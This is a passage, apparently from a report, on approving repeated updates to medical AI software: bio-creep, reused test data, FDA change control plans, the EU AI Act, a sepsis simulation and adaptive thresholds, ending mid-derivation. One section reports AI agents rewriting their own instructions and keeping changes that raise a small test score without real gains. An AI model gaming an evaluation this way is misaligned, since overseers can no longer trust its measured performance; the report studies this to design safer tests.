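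One way to reuse withheld cases is to reveal less about the results. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm that tells analysts whether a result on the withheld data is close to the result on the training data and, if it isn't, gives them a figure with random noise added. They proved that this prevents overfitting over many tests, though the number of tests depends on the size of the withheld set.

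*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studied an even stricter rule for medical software, under which developers learn only whether each change passed. Developers can still use each result to guide the next revision, so the second change has two possible versions, the third has four, and ten changes involve 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible tests. A simple correction that keeps the overall risk of approving any unacceptable change at 5% would allow each test a risk of only about 0.005%, so many good changes would fail.

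The researchers found a less wasteful method, which lets later tests reuse a change's share of the permitted risk if that change passes. It can also account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, the method approved substantially more beneficial changes while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one.

Limited feedback protects against overfitting to the cases, but not against a gap in the rubric. Graders who apply the original rubric to new notes will still pass those that lack the chest-pain instruction, so the independent clinicians need to be able to report problems the rubric doesn't cover.

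### Missing evidence about patients

Training on medical rubrics made answers worse in two studies, but neither measured harm to patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study that isolated the effect of using a grader's labels instead of clinicians' labels and tested the results independently. They propose training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label. Their recommendations are also untested, and they acknowledge that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints.

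Trials in ordinary care are possible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one that randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. It measured outcomes such as correct antibiotic use, for which it found no evidence of a difference. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the system's outputs linked to its red alerts and rated 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A similar trial could compare a scribe before and after a change chosen using a grader's scores.

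The patient in the chest-pain example heard the instruction from the doctor, so leaving it out of the note might do no harm. But the omission could matter a great deal if the patient later relies on a written summary or another doctor relies on the note. The studies of graders count missing facts, but they don't measure how often an omission delays care.

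## Small approved losses that add up: simulations of repeated medical software updates

A non-inferiority margin limits the loss from one update, but not the total loss from a series of updates. Each version can pass a sound test against its predecessor while the software becomes far worse than the version the hospital first accepted.

A series of approved updates can make medical software worse in two ways, which need different remedies. The margin permits small real losses, which add up over successive updates. Tests also sometimes pass a version they should reject, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests.

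### Permitted losses and testing errors

If software catches 90% of dangerous cases (a sensitivity of 0.90), and a rule allows each new version's sensitivity to be up to 0.01 lower than the current version's, then 20 updates that use the whole margin reduce sensitivity to 0.90 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.70. Out of 1,000 dangerous cases, the software now misses 300 instead of 100, even though every update followed the rule and every test result was correct.

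The remedy is to judge every new version against a fixed reference. If the hospital compares each version with the original instead of the previous one, sensitivity can't fall below 0.89, however many updates there are.

The chance of approving a useless update by mistake grows with the number of updates tested. Suppose a manufacturer proposes 20 useless updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is 64%. Comparing every update with the original version doesn't change this, because each comparison carries the same 5% risk. The remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

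Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when a developer reuses test data without correcting for it. The developer started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it, and tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but at least one inferior change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by an average of 0.025. Corrected methods kept the risk of any wrong approval to 10%.

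### Bio-creep in simulated software

Drug researchers call it bio-creep when drugs gradually get worse across a series of trials, each of which requires the new drug to be only nearly as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether this could happen to medical software if companies could release updates without a new review each time. They considered the risk greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily. Companies may also have commercial reasons to release updates that don't help patients, since rivals find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

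The simulated software classified patients as having a disease or not. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 0.05 and at least one of them improved. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. Every update was acceptable, but each pair of consecutive updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. A well-meaning company could cause a similar decline by making its software cheaper or simpler.

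The researchers compared six policies, running each simulation 50 times. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. In the third, the company retrained its model on a growing dataset.

| Policy | What a new version must match | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals | Average sensitivity, retraining on more data |
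|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than chance | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Reset | The current version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| aACP-BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| aACP-BABR | Every version approved so far, with a more flexible error limit | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

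When the proposed updates got worse over time, the Reset policy approved about nine of them, and both sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The Baseline policy, which uses a fixed reference, kept both at about 0.78.

Baseline did much worse when the proposals rose and fell in quality. It compared each one with the original version, which had a sensitivity of 0.70, so it protected that starting level but not later gains. Once the software had reached 0.80, a version that had lost most of that gain could still pass. Baseline approved about 42 updates, while Reset approved about three and ended with the highest sensitivity.

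### How the two guaranteed policies work

The letters aACP stand for automatic algorithmic change protocol, a set of rules for approving updates without human intervention. BAC stands for bad approval count. Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one where the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, not just the current one. In the simulations, aACP-BAC limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. It works as follows:

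1. When the company proposes a version, the policy sets the error rate for its test in advance. The error rates of all the tests in the window must add up to no more than 0.2, so with one proposal per round each test gets about 1.3%.
2. The test compares the proposal with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full 1.3%, because a bad version can get through only by wrongly passing the first comparison it should fail.
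3. If the data are inconclusive, the proposal stays under review for a few more rounds while new data arrive. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the proposal must match that one too.
4. Once a test is old enough to leave the window, its share of the 0.2 becomes available for new tests.

Comparing each proposal with every approved version raises the minimum acceptable performance after each gain. If sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and the margin is 0.01, later versions must have a sensitivity of at least 0.94. This protects against a long decline, as Baseline does, and also protects recent gains, as Reset does.

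The other policy, aACP-BABR (short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements. An approved version becomes a benchmark if further tests show it is better than the last benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. Each new benchmark in the window adds 0.2 to the total error rate allowed, so the first one doubles it to 0.4. A separate limit applies to versions that become benchmarks by mistake. The policy counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could otherwise raise its limit by switching back and forth between two versions of nearly equal quality.

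Both policies prevented bio-creep in the first two simulations, but they delayed good updates. In the retraining simulation, their average sensitivity was 0.825, compared with 0.840 for Reset, so they missed 15 more of every 1,000 dangerous cases over the whole run. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, because the proposed updates eventually became so much better that even a strict test could confirm the improvement.

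When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 0.753 with aACP-BAC, 0.757 with aACP-BABR and 0.790 with Blind. Approving everything works well when the proposals are good, but a regulator can't know in advance whether they will be.

Less wasteful corrections, such as the one Feng and colleagues devised for reused test data, can recover some of the lost time. In a simulation where most changes were beneficial, their correction approved an average of 5.5 out of 15 changes instead of two, and the final AUC was 0.80 instead of 0.75.

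The guarantee also covers only one window at a time. Over 150 rounds, a limit of 0.2 per 15 rounds allows about two bad approvals. If the window never ended, an automatic policy would eventually use up the permitted error and block nearly all updates, good or bad. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts conduct a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling the updates in between.

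### When the patient population changes

aACP-BAC limits the chance of misjudging a version on past patients, but these guarantees depend on future patients resembling those in the test data. The researchers also simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. aACP-BAC approved some of them when they happened to look good, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original version.

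*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for this situation called learning to approve (L2A). It lets the software abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, with a known penalty for doing so. L2A runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving everything to always abstaining. After each period, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures that strategy's errors and λ controls how fast the weights change.

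If two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period, a λ of 1.6 gives the better one 58% of the weight after one period and 96% after ten. If every version of the software starts to fail, the weight shifts towards abstaining.

Feng proved that L2A's average loss stays within a chosen margin of the cost of abstaining. The proof assumes that the population changes by no more than a known amount between periods, that the cost of abstaining is known, and that each period provides accurate outcomes for a representative sample of patients. In four simulated settings, a version of L2A with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy.

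However, the guarantee is loose. Feng set the penalty for abstaining equal to the original model's loss and the margin at 60% of that penalty, so the average loss could be 60% higher than the original's without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a single average measure, so sensitivity could fall while the average held steady. Abstaining is also only safe if doctors have time for the extra cases.

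### Methods from 2026

AI agents can now rewrite their own instructions many times in one run, so testing errors can build up within hours. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied agents that kept any change that raised their score on 40 test questions. When no large improvement was available, the agents kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check found that 72% to 100% of these did not help. The weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

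PACE replaces this rule with a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 when only the new version answers a question correctly, and by 0.5 when only the old version does. The agent keeps the change if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions. A useless change then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but that limit applies to each proposal separately. Over 20 independent useless proposals, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

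The total risk can stay below a fixed limit even if the updates never stop, provided that each test gets a small enough share. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the *r*th test a share of

6*B* / (π²*r*²),

where *B* is the total risk allowed. The shares add up to *B* because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If *B* is 5%, the first test gets about 3% and the twentieth gets 0.0076%.

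The researchers tried the method on software that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of medicine to the body. A language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs, and each update had to pass a test on newly simulated drug studies. The researchers also compared every version with the same standard statistical analysis to stop small differences from accumulating. Without these checks, the rate of false claims of equivalence reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%. With them, it never exceeded 4.5% in the simulated conditions used for approval.

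A second example, software that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app, shows the danger of tracking only improvements. When a rule approved every update that made the software better at detecting useful features, the rate of false launches reached 81.7%.

Unlike a hospital working with patients, Sun and colleagues could generate as many studies as they needed and knew the right answer to each one. Their guarantee also covers only the conditions they simulated. In up to 24 of 690 other conditions for the drug software, the error rate exceeded 5%, reaching 5.8% at most.

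*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of real cases that people have to check. If two versions of the software give the same answer for a patient, that case can't contribute to a difference in their accuracy, so reviewers need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In tests on harmless updates where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, this took a median of 327 checks instead of 2,906. If the versions disagree rarely enough, no checks are needed.

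That shortcut is risky when sensitivity matters. Suppose 5% of patients are in danger and the two versions disagree on 0.5% of all patients. Overall accuracy can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points, but if the disagreements are all patients in danger whom the new version misses, sensitivity falls by 10 points. The method can weight misses more heavily, but then fewer updates will qualify without checks.

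Balachandran limits testing errors by dividing the permitted error among all future tests, and argues that this rules out bio-creep, the accumulation of small approved losses. But losses can still accumulate, because each test compares a new version with the current one and allows a small loss. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 correct approvals could lower accuracy by almost 20 points. A hospital could limit the total loss by also testing each new version against the original. The number of checks needed would rise roughly with the square of the rate at which the two versions disagree.

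### Can a fixed reference become outdated?

A fixed reference can also go out of date. Feng trained a model to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews written in January 2008 and left it unchanged. By 2018, its average error had grown from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. If the sensitivity of a hospital's original software falls from 0.90 to 0.80 because the hospital's patients have changed, a new version with a sensitivity of 0.79 could pass the comparison.

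This is a good reason to replace the reference occasionally, but not at every update. One option is to adopt a new reference only after it has proved better than the old one on current patients, as aACP-BABR does with its benchmarks. Another is to choose a new reference at each expert review. With a margin of 0.01 and a review every two years, the permitted losses add up to at most 0.05 over ten years. If the reference changed with each monthly update, they could reach 0.24 in the first two years.

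A minimum sensitivity, like the one in the four-group example, protects patients even if the reference and the new version both get worse. Checking it takes more work than comparing the two versions. Cases that both versions miss cancel out when the two are compared but count against the minimum, so the hospital needs an audit sample to find them. If no version meets the minimum, the hospital needs another way to handle the cases, such as sending them to doctors.

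### What real hospitals may lack

A simulation can prove that a policy is unsafe by finding one plausible series of updates that makes it fail, but it can't show how often real companies would propose such a series. Feng and colleagues designed their first two simulations to provoke bad approvals, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.72 doesn't predict what would happen in practice.

The simulations also assume that someone correctly records what happened to each patient. One of the researchers' examples is a blood test for cancer. Doctors may define the diagnosis differently, and the test result affects who gets a diagnosis. If only patients with a positive result have further scans, the lack of confirmed diagnoses for the others can hide a fall in sensitivity. Checking cases because of a complaint or a bad outcome also biases the comparison, and Balachandran warns that selecting cases this way voids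 the guarantee. A company that selects its own test data also has an interest in the result.

Even with accurate records, a hospital may have too few patients to test an update reliably. Suppose two versions have the same sensitivity and disagree on 4% of dangerous cases. With a margin of 0.01 and an error rate of 5%, the hospital would need about 2,500 dangerous cases for an 80% chance of confirming that the new version is acceptable. At the 1.3% error rate in the aACP-BAC example, it would need about 3,800, or 76,000 patients for a single update if 5% of patients are in danger. Most hospitals would have to pool their data with others, update less often or accept a wider margin. A wider margin lets losses add up faster if the reference keeps moving.

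## Changes authorised in advance: the FDA, the EU and a test on sepsis data

The simulated companies could release updates without asking a regulator. A real company that sells medical software in the US normally has to apply to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A separate application for every retraining would be slow, so since December 2022 US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a set of future changes along with the device. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule that does not yet apply.

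Neither set of rules gives numerical criteria for accepting an update. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) turned the rules into a working procedure at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm and tested it on records of patients with and without sepsis.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

A company lists its future changes in a Predetermined Change Control Plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. Like the version the FDA issued in December 2024, it asks for three parts:

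- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results a new version must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release each covered change without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA advises companies to propose only a few specific changes that they can test, and to keep the device within its intended use. The company can install updates itself or let the software do so automatically, and it can make the same update to every device or adapt each one to its hospital.

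The guidance is only advice, but a company that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product. If a new version fails its test, the company should record the failure and not release that version. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if a data file was broken, but a company that looks for such causes only after failures gives weak updates a second chance to pass by luck.

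The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, in which small losses in performance, each approved, add up over successive versions.

Makers get most new devices onto the US market by showing that each is as safe and effective as a product already on sale. If that older product has a change control plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version the FDA authorised, without the changes its maker has since made under the plan. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. The standard therefore changes only at full reviews, much as Feng and colleagues suggested for their automatic policies.

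### A threshold change inside a plan and one outside

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device. After retraining, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The company can release the update, tell users about it and file the results in its own records.

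A company could write the same kind of plan for the alarm threshold. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and the plan allows that figure to fall by up to 2 percentage points. The company raises the threshold, which cuts false alarms by 30%. Tests show a sensitivity of 89.5%, with a confidence interval entirely above 88%, so the plan covers the change. A still higher threshold would halve the false alarms but lower sensitivity to 86%, so it would need a new application. The limit stays at 88% for later updates too, because the allowed loss is relative to the original 90%.

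A change can also fall outside a plan when performance has not declined. In the FDA's example, a later version of the alarm software has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the company has to apply again.

In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. It follows the planned retraining method but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Changing the standard also requires a new application. This rule is important for systems with selective labels because a company that promised to have clinicians check a random sample of patients can't switch to counting only the patients who set off an alarm, even if that makes the software look better.

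### The EU rules on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

The article clearly covers a sepsis model that retrains itself on the outcomes of its own alerts. It is less clear whether it covers a fixed model whose operator raises the threshold by hand every few months after reading the alert log. The software doesn't learn in that case, but the loss of sensitivity can be the same. The article also sets no test for when a developer has reduced the risk enough.

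Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act is the counterpart to the FDA plan. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, and it normally needs a new one after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Afdideh and colleagues note that it is unclear which other changes are substantial.

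Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, medical devices remain subject to the EU's existing rules on devices.

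### How AEGIS decides on an update

AEGIS uses three datasets. The training dataset grows with every round. The developers test every version of the software on the golden dataset, a fixed group of patients that they never use for training. They also test the software on the drifting dataset, which contains the newest records, to see how well it works on current patients before they add those records to the training data.

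Each new version receives one of four decisions. The software checks the rules in order, starting with rejection, and stops at the first that applies. These are the main rules Afdideh and colleagues used for sepsis:

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity on the golden dataset is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model |
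| Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

The drift score is the share of 34 patient measurements whose distribution has shifted significantly in the newest records. A conditionally approved version can go into use with closer monitoring.

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use has a sensitivity below 0.65 on the newest records, if it does clearly worse on them than on the golden dataset, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

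These rules have a gap. A drift score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval and too low for the alarm, so a new version could receive full approval when 80% of the measurements had shifted, but only conditional approval when 50% had. Treating every score above 0.30 as a reason for closer monitoring would close the gap.

### Eleven rounds on sepsis data

The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital. Afdideh and colleagues set aside 4,067 of them as the golden dataset and trained the first model on 8,134. They then added new records and retrained the model ten times.

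| Round | Records added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | About 1,600 patients a round, same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0 | Approve, all five times |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
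| 8 | 100 with grossly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 with wrong diagnoses and added noise | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

The eleven rounds produced eight approvals, one conditional approval, one clinical review and one rejection. This was a simulation, and no hospital used the models. The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger each possible decision, so the results don't show how often real updates would fail. They also describe all their thresholds as illustrative. The model used measurements from each patient's whole stay, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of a hospital score that has to give a warning in time.

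One of the approvals appears to break the stated rules. In round 8, sensitivity was 0.697, or 0.026 below the first model's 0.723, when the permitted loss was 0.015. The previous version had gone to clinical review for a smaller loss of 0.021, so the round 8 version should have gone too, leaving seven approvals. The slip affects no patients here, but it shows why a company should have someone check that its software applies the plan it submitted.

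The permitted loss is also small compared with the effect of chance. If 8.8% of the golden patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, there were about 357 sepsis cases, and a loss of 0.015 in sensitivity is about five patients. A sensitivity of 0.723 measured on 357 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Comparisons between versions are less noisy than that interval suggests, because every version is tested on the same patients, but a difference of five to eight patients could still easily be due to chance.

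Afdideh and colleagues recommend using confidence intervals when a sample has fewer than about 500 patients, and consider a sample of 4,067 large enough to do without them. However, sensitivity is calculated only from the patients with sepsis, so its effective sample is smaller.

### Why the alarm can accompany an approval

The approval decision and the alarm are based on different models and different patients. In round 8, the 100 distorted records were too few to have much effect on a new model trained on almost 21,000, and that model did well enough on the golden dataset to be approved. The alarm went off because the model already in use did badly on the 100 distorted records. A real hospital might see something similar if a new laboratory system began reporting results in different units.

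Afdideh and colleagues argue that an alarm of this kind strengthens the case for releasing the new model, but this is true only if the new model performs better on the records that caused the alarm. The new model was approved based on the golden patients, whose measurements were normal, and was trained on almost the same data as its predecessor, so it might well fail on the distorted records too. Before switching models, a hospital should test both on the newest records and check whether the measurements in those records are correct.

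Round 10, which produced both a rejection and an alarm, is more serious because the current model appears to be failing and no acceptable replacement exists. Going back to an older version may not help. The hospital would need another way to watch for sepsis while staff investigate.

Here, too, the fault could be in the records. In the last batch, the researchers changed 80% of the sepsis diagnoses to "no sepsis" and gave 30% of the other patients a false diagnosis of sepsis. If 8.8% of the batch truly had sepsis, even a perfect model would appear to catch only about 6% of the recorded cases. The alarm correctly signalled a problem, but it couldn't show whether the model or the diagnoses were wrong.

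Rejecting the model doesn't remove the bad data. In the sepsis test, new records joined the training dataset whatever the decision, so after round 10 the corrupted batch made up 51% of it. The next version would learn from the same false diagnoses and probably fail too. In the general description of AEGIS, experts review new records before they join the training data. That would be a sensible safeguard if the experts can keep a bad batch out.

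### A rejected model with excellent precision

An operator who saw only the alert log would have thought the model rejected in round 10 was the best of all. Its specificity was 0.999, so it raised about four false alarms among some 3,700 patients without sepsis in the golden dataset. About 97% of its alerts were correct, compared with about half for the first model. But it missed some 204 sepsis cases, twice as many as the first model. The misses showed up in the golden dataset because it included the diagnoses of patients who triggered no alert.

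Much of the damage probably came from the threshold. After each retraining, the software chose a new threshold, aiming to catch 75% of sepsis cases in the training records. False diagnoses in those records led it to set the threshold too high. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, of 0.912, against 0.922 for the first model. A lower threshold would therefore probably have restored most of the lost sensitivity.

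The clinical review in round 7 has a similar explanation. Sensitivity dropped from 0.809 to 0.702 in one round, while specificity rose and AUC stayed at 0.922. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the drop to data from the second hospital, but the unchanged AUC suggests that the model caught fewer cases mainly because its threshold had moved. A review is still the right response, since the threshold affects patients as much as the model does, but the reviewers should try resetting the threshold before they blame the training data.

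The rules were much less strict about false alarms. Between round 0 and round 9, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert rose from 6.7% to 14.4%, yet AEGIS gave the round 9 version full approval. The comparison with the first model covered only sensitivity, and specificity was still well above its minimum of 0.60. A hospital that installed this version would have about twice as many false alarms, and staff might respond by ignoring alerts or asking for a higher threshold.

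The sepsis rules also did not protect recent gains. After sensitivity reached 0.824 in round 9, a new version at 0.71 could still have qualified for approval, because its sensitivity would be within 0.015 of the first model's. The Baseline policy in the earlier simulations had the same weakness.

### A stricter rule for brain scans

In a second test, on software that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans, Afdideh and colleagues chose a rule that does protect gains. They rejected any version that did worse than the last released one on the golden dataset or fell below a fixed floor. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 1 when the software's outline matches the experts' exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap.

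AEGIS approved the seventh version, which scored 0.742. It rejected all five later versions, although their scores of 0.698 to 0.723 were above the floor of 0.676.

Whether the rejections were right is debatable. The golden dataset contained scans of 200 patients who had already had treatment, but the later training data came from patients who had not yet had surgery. As the software learned from these pre-surgery scans, its score on incoming batches rose from 0.836 to 0.931, while its score on the golden dataset slipped. A hospital that mostly scans patients after treatment should keep the seventh version, but one that mostly scans them before surgery might do better with a later version, or with a golden dataset that resembles its own patients.

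The rule also allowed no margin for chance. Scores varied widely between patients, so with only 200 patients, a version exactly as good as the last would often score slightly lower and fail. The rules in the sepsis test were too loose, and let later versions lose a large gain. Allowing each new version to score slightly below the best approved version, but no lower, would avoid both faults.

### Loosening human review by counting patients

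Regulators can also agree in advance to reduce human supervision while the software stays the same. Suppose a state approves a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne medication without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

In this hypothetical pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. From patient 501 on, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

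If each step depends only on the number of patients, with no required level of accuracy, the 101st patient gets a prescription without prior approval even if the physician corrected 40 of the first 100. The state or the company could still stop the pilot, but that would depend on someone's judgement at the time, and the company has an interest in moving to the next step.

Even if the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the standard statistical bound. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors do little harm, but they would be too high for drugs that can kill.

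A rule based on results would be easy to add. For example, the state could require no more than two corrections in the first 100 prescriptions. An AI that made errors in 1% of cases would pass about 92% of the time, and one that made errors in 5% would pass about 12%. The state could also use the weekly sample to restore full review if the physician found too many errors.

The pilot has an advantage over an alert log because the physician sees every prescription at first and then checks a sample. But if the sample includes only prescriptions, the physician won't see patients whom the AI wrongly turned away.

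### Who sets the floor and who can lower it

Under the FDA system, the company proposes the acceptance criteria and the FDA decides whether to authorise them. In its alarm example, the FDA uses letters in place of a baseline sensitivity and a margin, and tells companies to give specific values in a real plan. This makes sense because the guidance covers products as different as skin-lesion apps and ventilators. But two companies with similar products could therefore have different margins, and a hospital would have to look for them in each product's public summary. Under the EU's Article 43(4), the developer likewise determines the changes in advance.

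Afdideh and colleagues based their sepsis floor of 0.65 on the performance of existing models in published reviews. Meeting such a floor shows that a new model is about as good as others, but doesn't establish that missing 35% of sepsis cases is acceptable. Afdideh and colleagues say a real product would need a formal hazard analysis, which is closer to basing the floor on the harm from each kind of error.

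Another of their limits requires that at least 90% of the patients the model doesn't flag are free of sepsis. In a group where 8.8% have sepsis, a program that never flags anyone meets this floor without protecting anyone, because 91.2% of the group is free of sepsis. The separate floor on sensitivity rules out such a program.

A company with an FDA plan generally can't relax its safety limit on its own, because the FDA expects a change to the plan to require a new application, which someone outside the company has to approve. This is better than leaving the limit to a team that reviews its own alerts and can relax it when the alerts become a nuisance.

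The limit could still loosen over several applications. If each new authorisation lets the company treat its current version as the original, and each plan allows sensitivity to fall by 2 percentage points, five plans could lower it from 90% to 80%. FDA reviewers would see the current performance each time and could refuse, but under its guidance, the agency does not intend to re-examine changes that followed an authorised plan. Reviewers could prevent the decline by asking each time for a comparison with the first version the FDA authorised, or by keeping the same minimum sensitivity in every plan.

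A plan also covers only what the manufacturer does. Some software, such as Epic's sepsis model, lets each hospital choose its own alert threshold. A hospital could then give up far more sensitivity with one change of setting than the plan permits the manufacturer to lose over years of updates. To control this, the plan would have to limit the thresholds hospitals can choose, or the hospital would need its own sensitivity floor.

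### Declines that no one has to report

The FDA collects reports of injuries that medical devices may have caused in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues (cited by Afdideh and colleagues) reviewed 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, just over one per device, and judged the system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't qualify as an adverse event, so the system has no category for reporting it.

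Suppose a program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% over three years. Out of every 1,000 dangerous cases, it now misses 200 instead of 100. Each miss looks like the errors the program has always made, and staff may never learn that the program should have alerted them. Even if they reported every injury, the reports wouldn't include the number of dangerous cases the program handled, so nobody could calculate its sensitivity from them.

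EU law has a similar limitation. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced in the online AI Act Explorer, defines a serious incident as one leading to outcomes such as death or serious damage to health. The same recital says that companies should monitor their systems after sale, partly because of the risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring can detect a decline that incident reports miss, but only if the company measures the right thing.

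The FDA raises this problem in a list of questions for companies writing a plan. It asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, how they will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether they have criteria for restoring an earlier version. The guidance doesn't require any particular answer, so a company could promise to audit a monthly sample of patients who triggered no alert, or it could promise to review complaints.

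AEGIS's alarm for the model in use is a partial answer. Its drift score needs no diagnoses, so it can warn quickly, but it detects only changes in patients' measurements. If the same measurements start to indicate a higher risk of sepsis, perhaps because a resistant infection is spreading, the score stays at zero. The alarm's other two checks can detect that change, but they need correct diagnoses for recent patients, including those the model did not flag. They can also count successful treatment as a false alarm, as happened with the retrained patient-risk models.

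## Algorithms that move a threshold while holding an error rate

A change control plan sets a limit in advance and tests each new version against it. Statisticians have developed algorithms that instead move the decision threshold after every decision, with a proven limit on how far the error rate can stray from a target. Some of these limits hold no matter how the cases change, which makes the algorithms attractive for feedback loops. But most of the limits apply only to the average error rate, and the simplest algorithm will make a system less safe if its error rate is well below the target.

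### One step after every decision

That algorithm is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Suppose a hospital's software answers a patient's question by itself when its confidence score reaches the threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a nurse. An error is a wrong answer that the software gave by itself. After each question, the rule sets

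new threshold = old threshold + step × (error − target),

where "error" is 1 if the software made an error and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.0095, and every other question lowers it by 0.0005. One error cancels 19 questions without one, so the threshold stops drifting when one question in 20 ends in an error. In an alert system, where a lower threshold is more cautious, the operator would subtract the adjustment instead of adding it.

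The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After *T* questions, the threshold has moved by the step times (number of errors − target × *T*). Dividing by step × *T* gives

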